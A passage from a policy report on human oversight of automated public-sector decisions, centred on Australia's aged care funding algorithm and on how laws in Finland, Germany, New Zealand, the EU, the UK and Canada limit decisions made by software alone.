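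### Real and simulated reviewers

Much of the evidence for learning to defer comes from tests with simulated reviewers. Madras and colleagues, Saketos and colleagues, Mou and colleagues, and Ramgolam and colleagues simulated the reviewers in their tests, as did Mozannar and Sontag in most of theirs. Researchers choose the pattern of a simulated reviewer's mistakes, and that pattern often depends on information available to the model, which makes it easier for the system to learn when to defer.

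Real people made the decisions in the studies of emergency patients and chest X-rays and in the two experiments on providing information. Only the emergency doctors were doing their normal work, and that study tested whether they knew something extra but did not send them any cases.

None of these researchers tested a deferral rule on decisions by benefits caseworkers, loan officers or immigration officials. The homelessness records from St. Louis come close, but the researchers used only the recorded facts to estimate which service would have been better for each household. If a caseworker made an exception because of something the household had said, it would look like a mistake in that data.

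## What the reviewer can see, has time for and is allowed to change

Methods for choosing which cases go to a person rely on that person being able to correct a wrong result. People take part at every stage of Australia's aged care assessments. A trained assessor interviews the older person, usually at home, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Software then sets the level of funding for help at home, but since 1 November 2025 the law has not let the assessor, or the official who approves the decision, choose a different level.

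### What assessors enter and what the algorithm sets

The money comes from a programme called Support at Home, which has eight funding levels. People with smaller needs can get basic help from an older programme, the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, and some people qualify for neither. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), the algorithm uses three kinds of information:

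- how well the person can manage daily tasks such as walking, bathing, cooking and handling money
- how far the person's needs are already being met
- "compounding factors" that make the person's needs more complex, such as medical conditions, incontinence, poor mental health or the lack of a carer

The algorithm is a set of fixed rules, so the same answers always produce the same level. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how soon the funding arrives.

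The assessor's work then goes to an assessment delegate, the official who makes the formal decision. The delegate can compare the answers with the assessor's notes. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, told a Senate committee that the legislation does not let the delegate override the level, and Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for in that case.

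The delegate would also struggle to recalculate the level by hand. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the criteria for each level, but in October 2025 a department official wrote in an internal email that the Rules cover only the first two kinds of information. The Rules do not include the equations for the compounding factors. The email was released under freedom of information with the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026).

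### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025 the department's guide still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result (HelloCare, 2025). The new Aged Care Act and Support at Home began on 1 November, and the manual released with them told assessors to accept the result whenever they recommended continuing help at home.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared answers for staff who objected. One draft question began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and was about how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right. The department's answer was that it had built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments and that assessors would still use their judgement in completing the questionnaire. Another question was whether the calculation would take account of hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer described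 the three kinds of information and did not mention hardship.

Those 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, mainly to give an opinion on whether they were fit for building a system to work alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also advised running such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. The department later refined the algorithm with more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25.

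The software still has an override button, because assessors need it to recommend other kinds of care, such as a short course of rehabilitation, end-of-life support or a place in a residential home. They must select a reason and describe it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that using the button to change one home-support level to another is "unlawful". It monitors the button's use and raises breaches with the organisations that employ the assessors. An assessor who thinks a person needs more help than the algorithm allows may be able to recommend a residential home, if the person meets the criteria, but cannot recommend more help at home.

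### The case for consistency

The government defends the ban as fair. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, called the interview with the older person the subjective part of the process and the application of the rules the objective part. A person always does the interview, a second person checks the data, and the same rules then apply to everyone, whichever organisation carries out the assessment. The manual adds that consistent results help older people and their families trust the system.

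Rae also said that the median wait for an assessment was now consistently under a month, whereas some people had waited ten months under the old system. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, when about 113,150 people were waiting. An average is not directly comparable with a median, but waits have probably become shorter. That improvement does not depend on the ban, because recording a disagreement adds little time to a complex assessment that already takes up to three hours.

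The limited budget is a better reason for the ban. Raising one person's level leaves less money for others, and assessors who have just met a frail person have more reason to raise the level than to lower it. Scores can easily be inflated this way, as they were when child welfare staff in Wisconsin raised them to retain foster parents. Assessors also judge differently, and some families argue their case better than others.

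This defence still assumes that people who give the same answers have the same needs. That is untrue when the questionnaire leaves out something important, and nobody in the process is then allowed to correct the level.

### Motor neurone disease

Motor neurone disease progressively destroys the nerves that control movement. People live for an average of 27 months after diagnosis, according to MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), and in that time many come to need breathing equipment, communication devices and changes to their homes. The charity's chief executive, Clare Sullivan, said the aged care tool assesses people on how they present on one day, and that nobody asks whether they have a degenerative disease.

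The manual seems to contradict her second point, because it lists medical conditions among the compounding factors. Both accounts could be true if the tool records a diagnosis in general terms or gives it little weight. Even a correctly recorded diagnosis would describe only the present, unless a rule linked it to the expected rate of decline. The Wisconsin questionnaire had the same gap, since it covered the past 30 days and had no place to record an illness that returned every holiday season.

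MND Australia also reports that people with the disease receive every level of funding. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because someone diagnosed last month may need much less help than someone who can no longer swallow. One woman's case is stronger evidence. She received a much lower level of funding than before, although her health had worsened. After a reassessment, she was told that the algorithm's result could not be changed.

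On 3 June 2026 the government announced it would amend the Rules to give people with motor neurone disease urgent priority. Rae called this a temporary pathway and ordered a review of the whole priority system within three months. The change affects how long people wait, not how the algorithm sets their funding level, and it does not help people with other diseases that progress just as fast.

### What the reviews found

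A person who disagrees with a level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department for a review. Aged Care Guide reports 989 such requests under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old one. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept the decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
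| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not reported | 65 |

The Australian department changed the result in 59% of the 224 requests that led to a reported decision either way. Nebraska reversed none of its decisions in 107 appeals. The Australian figure does not show how often the algorithm is wrong, because people with good grounds are more likely to ask for a review. Reviewers also have to follow the Rules, so many of the successful requests were probably about wrong answers in the questionnaire rather than facts it had no place for.

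Rae pointed out that only about half of one per cent of assessments go to review. With more than 130,000 assessments in the first quarter of 2026, that is about 650 requests a quarter. If the department changed 22% of them, as it did with the 606, it would correct about 140 decisions. But the closures of American disability offices suggest that many people who need a correction never ask for one. If only one in ten people with a wrong level asked, there would be about 1,400 wrong levels each quarter, though nobody has measured the real proportion.

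### Changing the answers but not the result

Until the end of June 2026, an assessor could not edit a questionnaire after finalising it, even to correct an obvious slip. A delegate can now send it back, only once per assessment, for the assessor to change the answers and the software to recalculate the level. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the delegate can see both the original and the revised result, and that the level may stay the same. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a potential workaround that lets the department avoid admitting there is a problem.

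The new procedure is useful when the assessor has made a mistake. If the assessor recorded that a woman could shower alone when she can't, the delegate may notice that the answer doesn't match the notes, and correcting it may correct the level. The procedure doesn't help the person with motor neurone disease whose answers are all accurate.

Allowing assessors to change only the answers could also encourage them to replace accurate answers with inaccurate ones to raise a level they believe is too low. The limit of one return makes it harder to keep adjusting answers until the level rises, and the delegate can see that the result has changed. Even so, an open override with written reasons, like the one in Virginia, would leave a better record.

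### The Ombudsman and the Senate

Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt, the scheme under which the Australian government unlawfully demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. According to Aged Care Guide, Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, made the comparison because assessors cannot change the algorithm's result even when they disagree with it. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to return.

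The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* was started by someone whose partner has a brain tumour and received less support after a reassessment. The petitioner writes that the Senate has passed a bill to put people back in charge, and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

In July 2026 the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the sector's official watchdog, also criticised the tool in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee. She accepts that the algorithm's purpose is consistency, but argues that flaws in the tool, together with long waits and charges, are speeding up people's decline and their entry into hospitals and residential homes. She also argues that a rights-based system should not depend on older people complaining after they have been harmed.

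The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman had earlier criticised the cancellation of job seekers' payments. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the algorithms. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits automated decisions.

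The Ombudsman warned that the tool would be a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, the official who wrote the internal email had argued that it was not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. These positions are compatible, because experts can examine the equations only if they have access to them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this information to reproduce people's results.

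The department cited the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments in its defence. The Ombudsman replied that the department held its trials and consultations before the tool and the law took their present form. But according to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman did not check the algorithm's results against people's clinical needs or estimate how many were wrong. The investigation supports the criticism of how the department introduced and explained the tool, although it does not show whether the tool's typical result is good or bad.

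The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

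A month later, the Senate committee also called for clinicians to be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee used its interim report to ask for the legislation immediately and blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care.

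### Whether reviewers notice a wrong result

If Australia restores the override, the benefit will depend on whether people use it in the right cases. The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Software gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs and show staff wrong scores for some reports.

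*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score made no sense. An Australian assessor who has spent three hours with a person is in a similar position. A delegate who has only the questionnaire and the notes knows less, and would depend on the assessor to write down anything the questionnaire had no place for.

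Other studies are less encouraging, though they do not all find the same problem. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on two possible biases. Automation bias, or over-reliance, is following software despite warning signs from other sources. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

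| Participants | Did they follow an algorithm more than a human expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No evidence of this | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No evidence of this | Yes, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of this | No |

The civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many with immigrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for the same officials years later. The experiments also compared responses to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, so they cannot show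 that people are critical enough of either.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from software. Participants were as likely to follow software that discriminated as software designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the software's recommendations.

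Training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice had deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they had only the written case to check it against.

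These results differ partly because the reviewers knew different things. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When an applicant's situation does not fit the form, the reviewer can be better than the AI, but only after finding out the missing fact.

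### Green's objection to relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of dealing with the fault, and that person may end up taking the blame.

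Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then be able to review that justification and reject it.

Much of the research behind the first flaw concerns people who judge a prediction from roughly the same information as the software. It applies less well to an official who can phone the applicant and learn something new. Removing the reviewer's authority, as Australia did, also doesn't answer Green's criticism, because he wants better reasons for automating a decision in the first place.

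The second flaw he identifies applies directly to the Australian proposals. With an override in place, a minister could answer every complaint by saying that a clinician had been free to change the result, while nobody measured how often the algorithm was wrong or how often clinicians noticed. To test this, the department could have clinicians set a level for a random sample of assessments without seeing the algorithm's, then compare the two. This would show where the algorithm and clinical judgement differ, and whether clinicians agree with each other, which matters just as much to the government's argument about consistency.

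### Telling reviewers why they have a case

A reviewer who receives a file without explanation has to search all of it for the problem. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested what software should tell people when it passes a case to them. Participants judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras showed an animal. They were more accurate when they were told that the software had passed them a photograph because it could not decide reliably, but were not shown the software's answer.

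The photographs contained all the information participants needed, but the file in a misfit case does not contain everything the official needs. A useful reason would therefore have to direct the official to something outside the record. An official who reads "The applicant writes that his wife has moved to a nursing home" knows what to ask about, whereas "Low confidence" is only a warning to be careful. The German free-text field provides the more useful kind of reason because the taxpayer writes it.

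The experiment also suggests hiding the software's result until the reviewer has reached a view. The Australian correction procedure shows delegates the original and revised levels side by side, which helps them see what the correction changed. But a delegate with the power to override would probably judge more independently by choosing a level before seeing them.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

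Reviewers also need time. Australia completes 130,000 assessments a quarter, or about 10,000 a week. Suppose a review takes three hours, Atkinson's upper figure for a complex assessment, and the department has 20 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. They could review 200 cases a week.

If *A* cases arrive each week, staff can finish *C*, and *A* is larger than *C*, the queue after *n* weeks is *n*(*A* − *C*). Someone who joins it then waits

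*n*(*A* − *C*) / *C*

weeks before a reviewer opens the file. The table shows the position after one quarter, or 13 weeks.

| Share of assessments sent to review | Time for each review | New cases a week | Capacity a week | Queue after 13 weeks | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 hours | 100 | 200 | Short | Short |
| 3% | 3 hours | 300 | 200 | 1,300 | 6.5 weeks |
| 5% | 3 hours | 500 | 200 | 3,900 | 19.5 weeks |
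| 5% | 1.5 hours | 500 | 400 | 1,300 | About 3 weeks |

For a person with motor neurone disease, 19.5 weeks is about a sixth of the average time between diagnosis and death. Even if the share of cases sent to review fell from 5% to 1% after the first quarter, staff would need another 39 weeks to clear the 3,900 waiting cases.

Halving the time for each review shortens the wait, but hurried reviewers are likely to drop the phone call first. When an applicant's situation does not fit the form, the missing fact would come from that call. Hiring more reviewers works better, but keeping up with 500 cases a week would take 50 reviewers instead of 20. If the department moved the extra 30 from first assessments, other people would wait longer for theirs.

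Queues form even when staff can keep up on average, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of a single reviewer, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a review, where *u* is the share of working time spent on reviews. If reviews average three hours and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, cases wait an average of 12 working hours. At 95%, they wait 57 working hours, which is nearly two weeks at 30 hours a week. An agency that plans for reviewers to be busy all the time should therefore expect long delays.

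The harm from a delayed review depends on what the applicant receives in the meantime. If the agency pays at the algorithm's level until the review is over, a person who should have a higher level loses only the difference. The agency can pay that money later, but it can't make up for help with washing or eating that a person went without for four months.

The number of cases also depends on the legal test for a review. The Ombudsman's test, whether a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests, could cover many people. The "exceptional circumstances" test in the January 2027 route will probably cover fewer, which keeps the queue short partly by turning people away. Even under the present rules, the department still had 383 of the 989 requests open in early June.

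Some exceptions are common enough to justify their own rule. Once the Rules give everyone with motor neurone disease urgent priority, reviewers don't have to consider each person's priority separately, and staff have more time for circumstances that no rule covers yet.

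## Rules on which decisions a machine may finish alone

Australia's aged care law stops officials from changing the software's result, but many other laws limit which decisions software may complete without an official. The limit may depend on the type of decision, whether the applicant asks for a person, how much harm the system could do, or whether the decision is an approval or a refusal. These limits matter most when an applicant's situation does not fit the form but the record looks routine, because nothing else would prompt the agency to involve an official.

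### Finland: no case-by-case judgement

Finland's tax administration and its social insurance institution, Kela, automated decisions for years without a general law on the subject. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration's automation lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the Chancellor of Justice reached the same conclusion about Kela in 2021. Two government officials describe this history in a briefing on the reform (Vainio and Helin 2023, *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*). Parliament amended the Administrative Procedure Act, and the new rules took effect on 1 May 2023.

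The Act, in the translation of Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), lets software decide a matter that includes nothing requiring "case-specific consideration". If the matter does include something of that kind, software may still complete it once an official has assessed that part. Vainio and Helin list what counts as case-specific consideration:

- assessing someone's personal situation
- making an overall assessment
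- judging what would be expedient
- evaluating extra information given in an application

The last item helps applicants whose situation does not fit the form. If they explain an unusual circumstance in the application, an official should assess it, much as happens when a German taxpayer uses the free-text field. If they write nothing, their record will look routine and software may decide the case.

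The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which in practice excludes models that learn from data. Before using the software, the authority must document those rules in ordinary language and explain how it will investigate cases properly and avoid discrimination. A named person approves the document and is responsible for its lawfulness. For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules decided a particular case and where a person took part. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, states that an official decides any matter that needs further investigation.

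The decision must include a notice that software made it. People can demand a free review, which software may not decide. Parliament's administration committee also wanted agencies to tell people at the outset how to get their case to an official.

The law does not require this free review when software approves what the person asked for. That seems reasonable for a yes-or-no decision, but software can approve a benefit at too low a rate. If the 29-year-old woman who once lived in supported homeless accommodation had applied under such a rule, software could have approved her rent claim at the shared-room rate, and she might never have learned that she qualified for more. She might still have had a right to appeal under other laws.

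Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who studied responses to the government's consultation on the Finnish law, criticize this reliance on the individual. Digital administration makes people check the quality of decisions about themselves, according to *Empowering Citizens*, the University of Helsinki's press release on their study.

### Germany: no discretion in the law

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague legal standard has been met, as when examiners grade an essay. Courts review such judgements only to a limited extent.

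For example, regional broadcasters may automatically issue notices for the public broadcasting licence fee where neither kind of latitude exists, under a clause published as Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*.

Germany's test depends on the type of decision, so it does not identify applicants whose circumstances are unusual. Under that test, a machine could have made the decisions that cut Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit alone, because the regulations left officials no choice. The 2020 amendment gave officials a choice, so the same calculation would now need a person. The test would have protected claimants like Johnson only after the government had recognised their problem and written an exception for it.

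Legislators can also satisfy the test by removing discretion, as the 1986 Dutch statute on student grants did. No official then had the power to help students whose circumstances the statute overlooked.

A second German rule, the general duty to investigate the facts, partly makes up for this. It also applies to automated procedures, as Ludwigs and Velling point out in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*. In automated cases it works like the rule for German benefits, so it depends on people stating the relevant facts.

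Austria has a stricter rule. Existing procedural law requires a person to approve each decision, according to notes to a 2026 draft law, published by the Austrian Parliament. But approval may be little more than a formality, as it was in the Dutch grants office when officials only pressed a button.

### New Zealand: a promise outside the Act

New Zealand's welfare ministry describes its new powers in much the same terms as the Finnish and German laws. The ministry says on Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* page that it will automate decisions that follow clear criteria and need no discretion. The Act goes further and allows an automated system to "make any decision" under the provisions it covers, with appropriate safeguards, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

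New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* had both its first and third readings on 29 May 2026 and became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, 2026). In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, the Green Party's Menéndez March (2026) warned that the bill would leave more people without support they were legally entitled to. The ministry told the broadcaster RNZ that it would not use generative AI.

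The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), explains why the ministry wanted such a broad power. The existing Act gave officials discretion in places, so automating some processes would need a change in the law. The Privacy Commissioner supported stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. The ministry replied that the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

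The main safeguard is the ministry's automated decision-making standard, which the New Zealand Gazette published in *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) three weeks before the bill passed. The standard does not prohibit automating discretionary decisions, but staff must first identify the legal risks, which the manager accountable for the process may then reduce, remove or accept. The promise to automate only decisions without discretion is therefore a policy that the ministry could change without going back to Parliament.

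The standard is better on what happens after a decision. A person must handle any challenge, and must be able to correct the decision and look beyond what the software considered. That person could then take account of a fact the form had no place for, but only if the claimant challenges the decision.

Since 1 July 2026, software has reviewed payments to people who look after orphans or children whose parents cannot support them. According to the New Zealand Gazette, the software continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not reply by the deadline. The ministry also excludes children from a carer's benefit when they turn 18 unless the carer confirms that they are still dependent and in education. According to the disclosure statement, this change is expected to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years. The estimate does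 not distinguish between savings from young people who have left school and savings from entitled carers who missed a letter.

The software cannot distinguish a carer who is in hospital from one who has nothing to report. The ministry must give about 20 working days' notice where practicable, and carers can reply online, by phone or by post. These protections are useful, but an official would not learn from them why a particular carer had not answered.

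One of the ministry's rules directs staff to records that look routine. If someone has reported no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, staff must consider whether to ask for more information before continuing the benefit. The ministry describes this as a check on accuracy and compliance, but asking could also reveal that the person should be getting more.

### The right to ask for a person

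Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the article restricts such decisions but allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Organisations that use an exception must give people meaningful information about the logic of the decision and a chance to challenge it. National law can also authorise such decisions if it protects people's rights, and Finland adopted its 2023 rules partly to provide this authorisation.

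A lender cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee pass on a computer's decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely someone is to repay, producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that companies could use its exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision.

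Britain relaxed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most fully automated decisions as long as the people affected can find out about them, comment, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in disability benefit claims. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion article written while Parliament was considering the bill, argued that the proposed safeguards were too weak.

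The UK rules on automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* by the data protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, describes involvement as meaningful if someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO examined thought their software only supported decisions, but in practice many were using it to make them.

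The ICO distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention, which comes after an automated decision. Its guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* requires the organisation to have the decision reviewed by a person who can change it.

People can use a right to human intervention whether or not their record looks unusual. But the agency may already have stopped paying by the time a person asks, and many people will never ask.

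### Duties that depend on risk

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, those that assess people's creditworthiness, and those that help officials examine visa, asylum and residence applications. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying too much on the results, and disregard or reverse those results. Agencies and lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

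The Act does not require anyone to look at each application. An agency could comply by having trained staff monitor the system's results and intervene when something seems wrong, but a refusal that looked routine would give them no reason to intervene. The Act also covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written entirely by people. Finland's law allows only that kind of software to decide cases, so the two laws cover largely different systems.

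Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when the likely harm is greater. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. In the October 2023 version, software could decide alone at levels I and II, where harm would be fairly minor and easy to reverse, but a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV.

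A level applies to the whole system, so the department's score cannot reflect each applicant's circumstances. Refusing a visitor visa may count as reversible because the applicant can usually apply again, but the next application will come too late for someone who wanted to attend a parent's funeral.

### Software that may only approve

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. The department began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and extended the system in 2022 to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The sorting rules come partly from patterns in officers' past decisions and partly from the officers themselves.

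The system works in stages:

1. Software places each application in a group according to how complex it appears to be.
2. For the most straightforward group, it approves the applicant's eligibility, which mainly means accepting that the person is a genuine visitor who will leave.
3. An officer still checks whether an approved applicant is inadmissible, for example because of a criminal record, before issuing the visa.
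4. For every other application, an officer assesses eligibility as well.

The software may not refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The department rated the system at level II under the directive.

Under this rule, only an officer can refuse an application, so the software does not have to recognise an unusual case. The software may sort an applicant whose situation does not fit the form into any group. Unlike the software, the officer can read a letter or an explanation in the file.

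The table shows what different rules would do with the 1,000 applicants with identical records, assuming the law leaves no discretion. Twenty of them are entitled to a benefit, and the usual answer is a refusal.

| Rule | Cases an official handles before the refusal | Entitled people among them |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion (Germany's section 35a) | None | None |
| No case-specific consideration (Finland) | Applicants who added information | Those of the 20 who did so |
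| Right to ask for a person afterwards (Britain) | None | None |
| Canada's directive, levels I and II | None | None |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | 1,000 | 20 |
| Software may only approve | 1,000 | 20 |

If each review costs £60, reviewing all 1,000 cases would cost £3,000 for each entitled person, even if officials found all 20. An agency under pressure is also likely to rush the refusals, since they make up nearly all of the remaining work.

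Critics of the Canadian system doubt that fast approvals for some applicants are harmless to the rest. Petra Molnar and Lex Gill, two human rights researchers, warned in 2018 that automated immigration systems could reproduce discrimination in ways that applicants would struggle to see or challenge. If officers favoured certain kinds of traveller in the past, rules learned from their decisions will approve similar people quickly, and everyone else will wait longer for an officer. Officers may also become more suspicious of the applications that reach them, because the system has already approved the easy ones.

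Courts have mostly dealt with a different tool, Chinook, which displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet so that officers can work through them faster. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that software had really made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, using input assembled by software. It held that the test was whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence. An applicant can therefore win by showing that the officer ignored important evidence, but objecting to the software alone is unlikely to succeed.

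Letting software approve applications but not refuse them suits visas better than benefits, because a visa is largely a yes-or-no matter. A benefits system could approve every claim and still pay some people far too little. To protect claimants equally, the rule would need to send a case to an official whenever the software proposed to pay less than the maximum the person might qualify for, which could include most claims.

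### Australia's missing step

Australian job seekers must meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs to receive income support. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, those who repeatedly fail to do so collect demerit points, then lose one week's payment, then two weeks' payment, and finally have their payment cancelled. They must then wait four weeks and apply again. At the 2025 rate for someone with a partner, four weeks' payment came to about A$1,430.

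An official at Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, decided whether each job seeker had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. If the official found no excuse and recorded the failure, software cancelled the payment immediately. That matched the law, under which the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment.

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response in the job seeker's circumstances. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

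The software did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025, found that 964 people lost their income support in this way before the government paused such cancellations in July 2024. The cancellations were unlawful. After the pause, the system automatically cancelled payments to another 45 people under a related provision that the government did not suspend until September.

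An official took part in each case but answered only the question about the excuse. Neither the software nor the official's procedure had a step for deciding whether to cancel the payment, so a job seeker with a good reason to keep it could have explained that reason clearly and still lost the money.

#### How two agencies missed one word

The employment department wrote the amendment and Services Australia carried it out. According to the Ombudsman, the department's policy staff intended the new wording to support existing practice and thought the department's lawyers understood how the automation worked. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording, and later said the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions.

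Services Australia noticed the change in April 2021 and asked for details, calling a meeting "critically important". The two agencies met four days later, and the department repeated that no processes would need to change. Services Australia raised no further concerns. The bill went to Parliament a month later as part of a much larger package that was prepared quickly.

Quality checks also missed the problem, because they mostly examined whether officials had made individual decisions properly, and both agencies assumed that the automatic cancellation was lawful. An inspector who compared any of the 964 records with the agencies' instructions would have found nothing wrong, since the person had missed an obligation and had no accepted excuse.

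Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations four months later. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had left job seekers to bear the risk of its delay.

The 2022 law had also required the head of the department to establish a framework to protect people who use digital employment services, covering matters such as human rights and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the framework still did not exist. The consultancy Deloitte, which completed a review in June 2025, could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

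Finland's rules address this kind of failure by requiring an authority to make a new formal decision to use its software when the conditions for using it change. Vainio and Helin give a change in the law as an example. The person who approves the rules would then have to compare the word "may" in the law with what the software does. But this happens only if somebody notices that the amendment matters, and both Australian agencies failed to notice this.

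#### Fettering discretion

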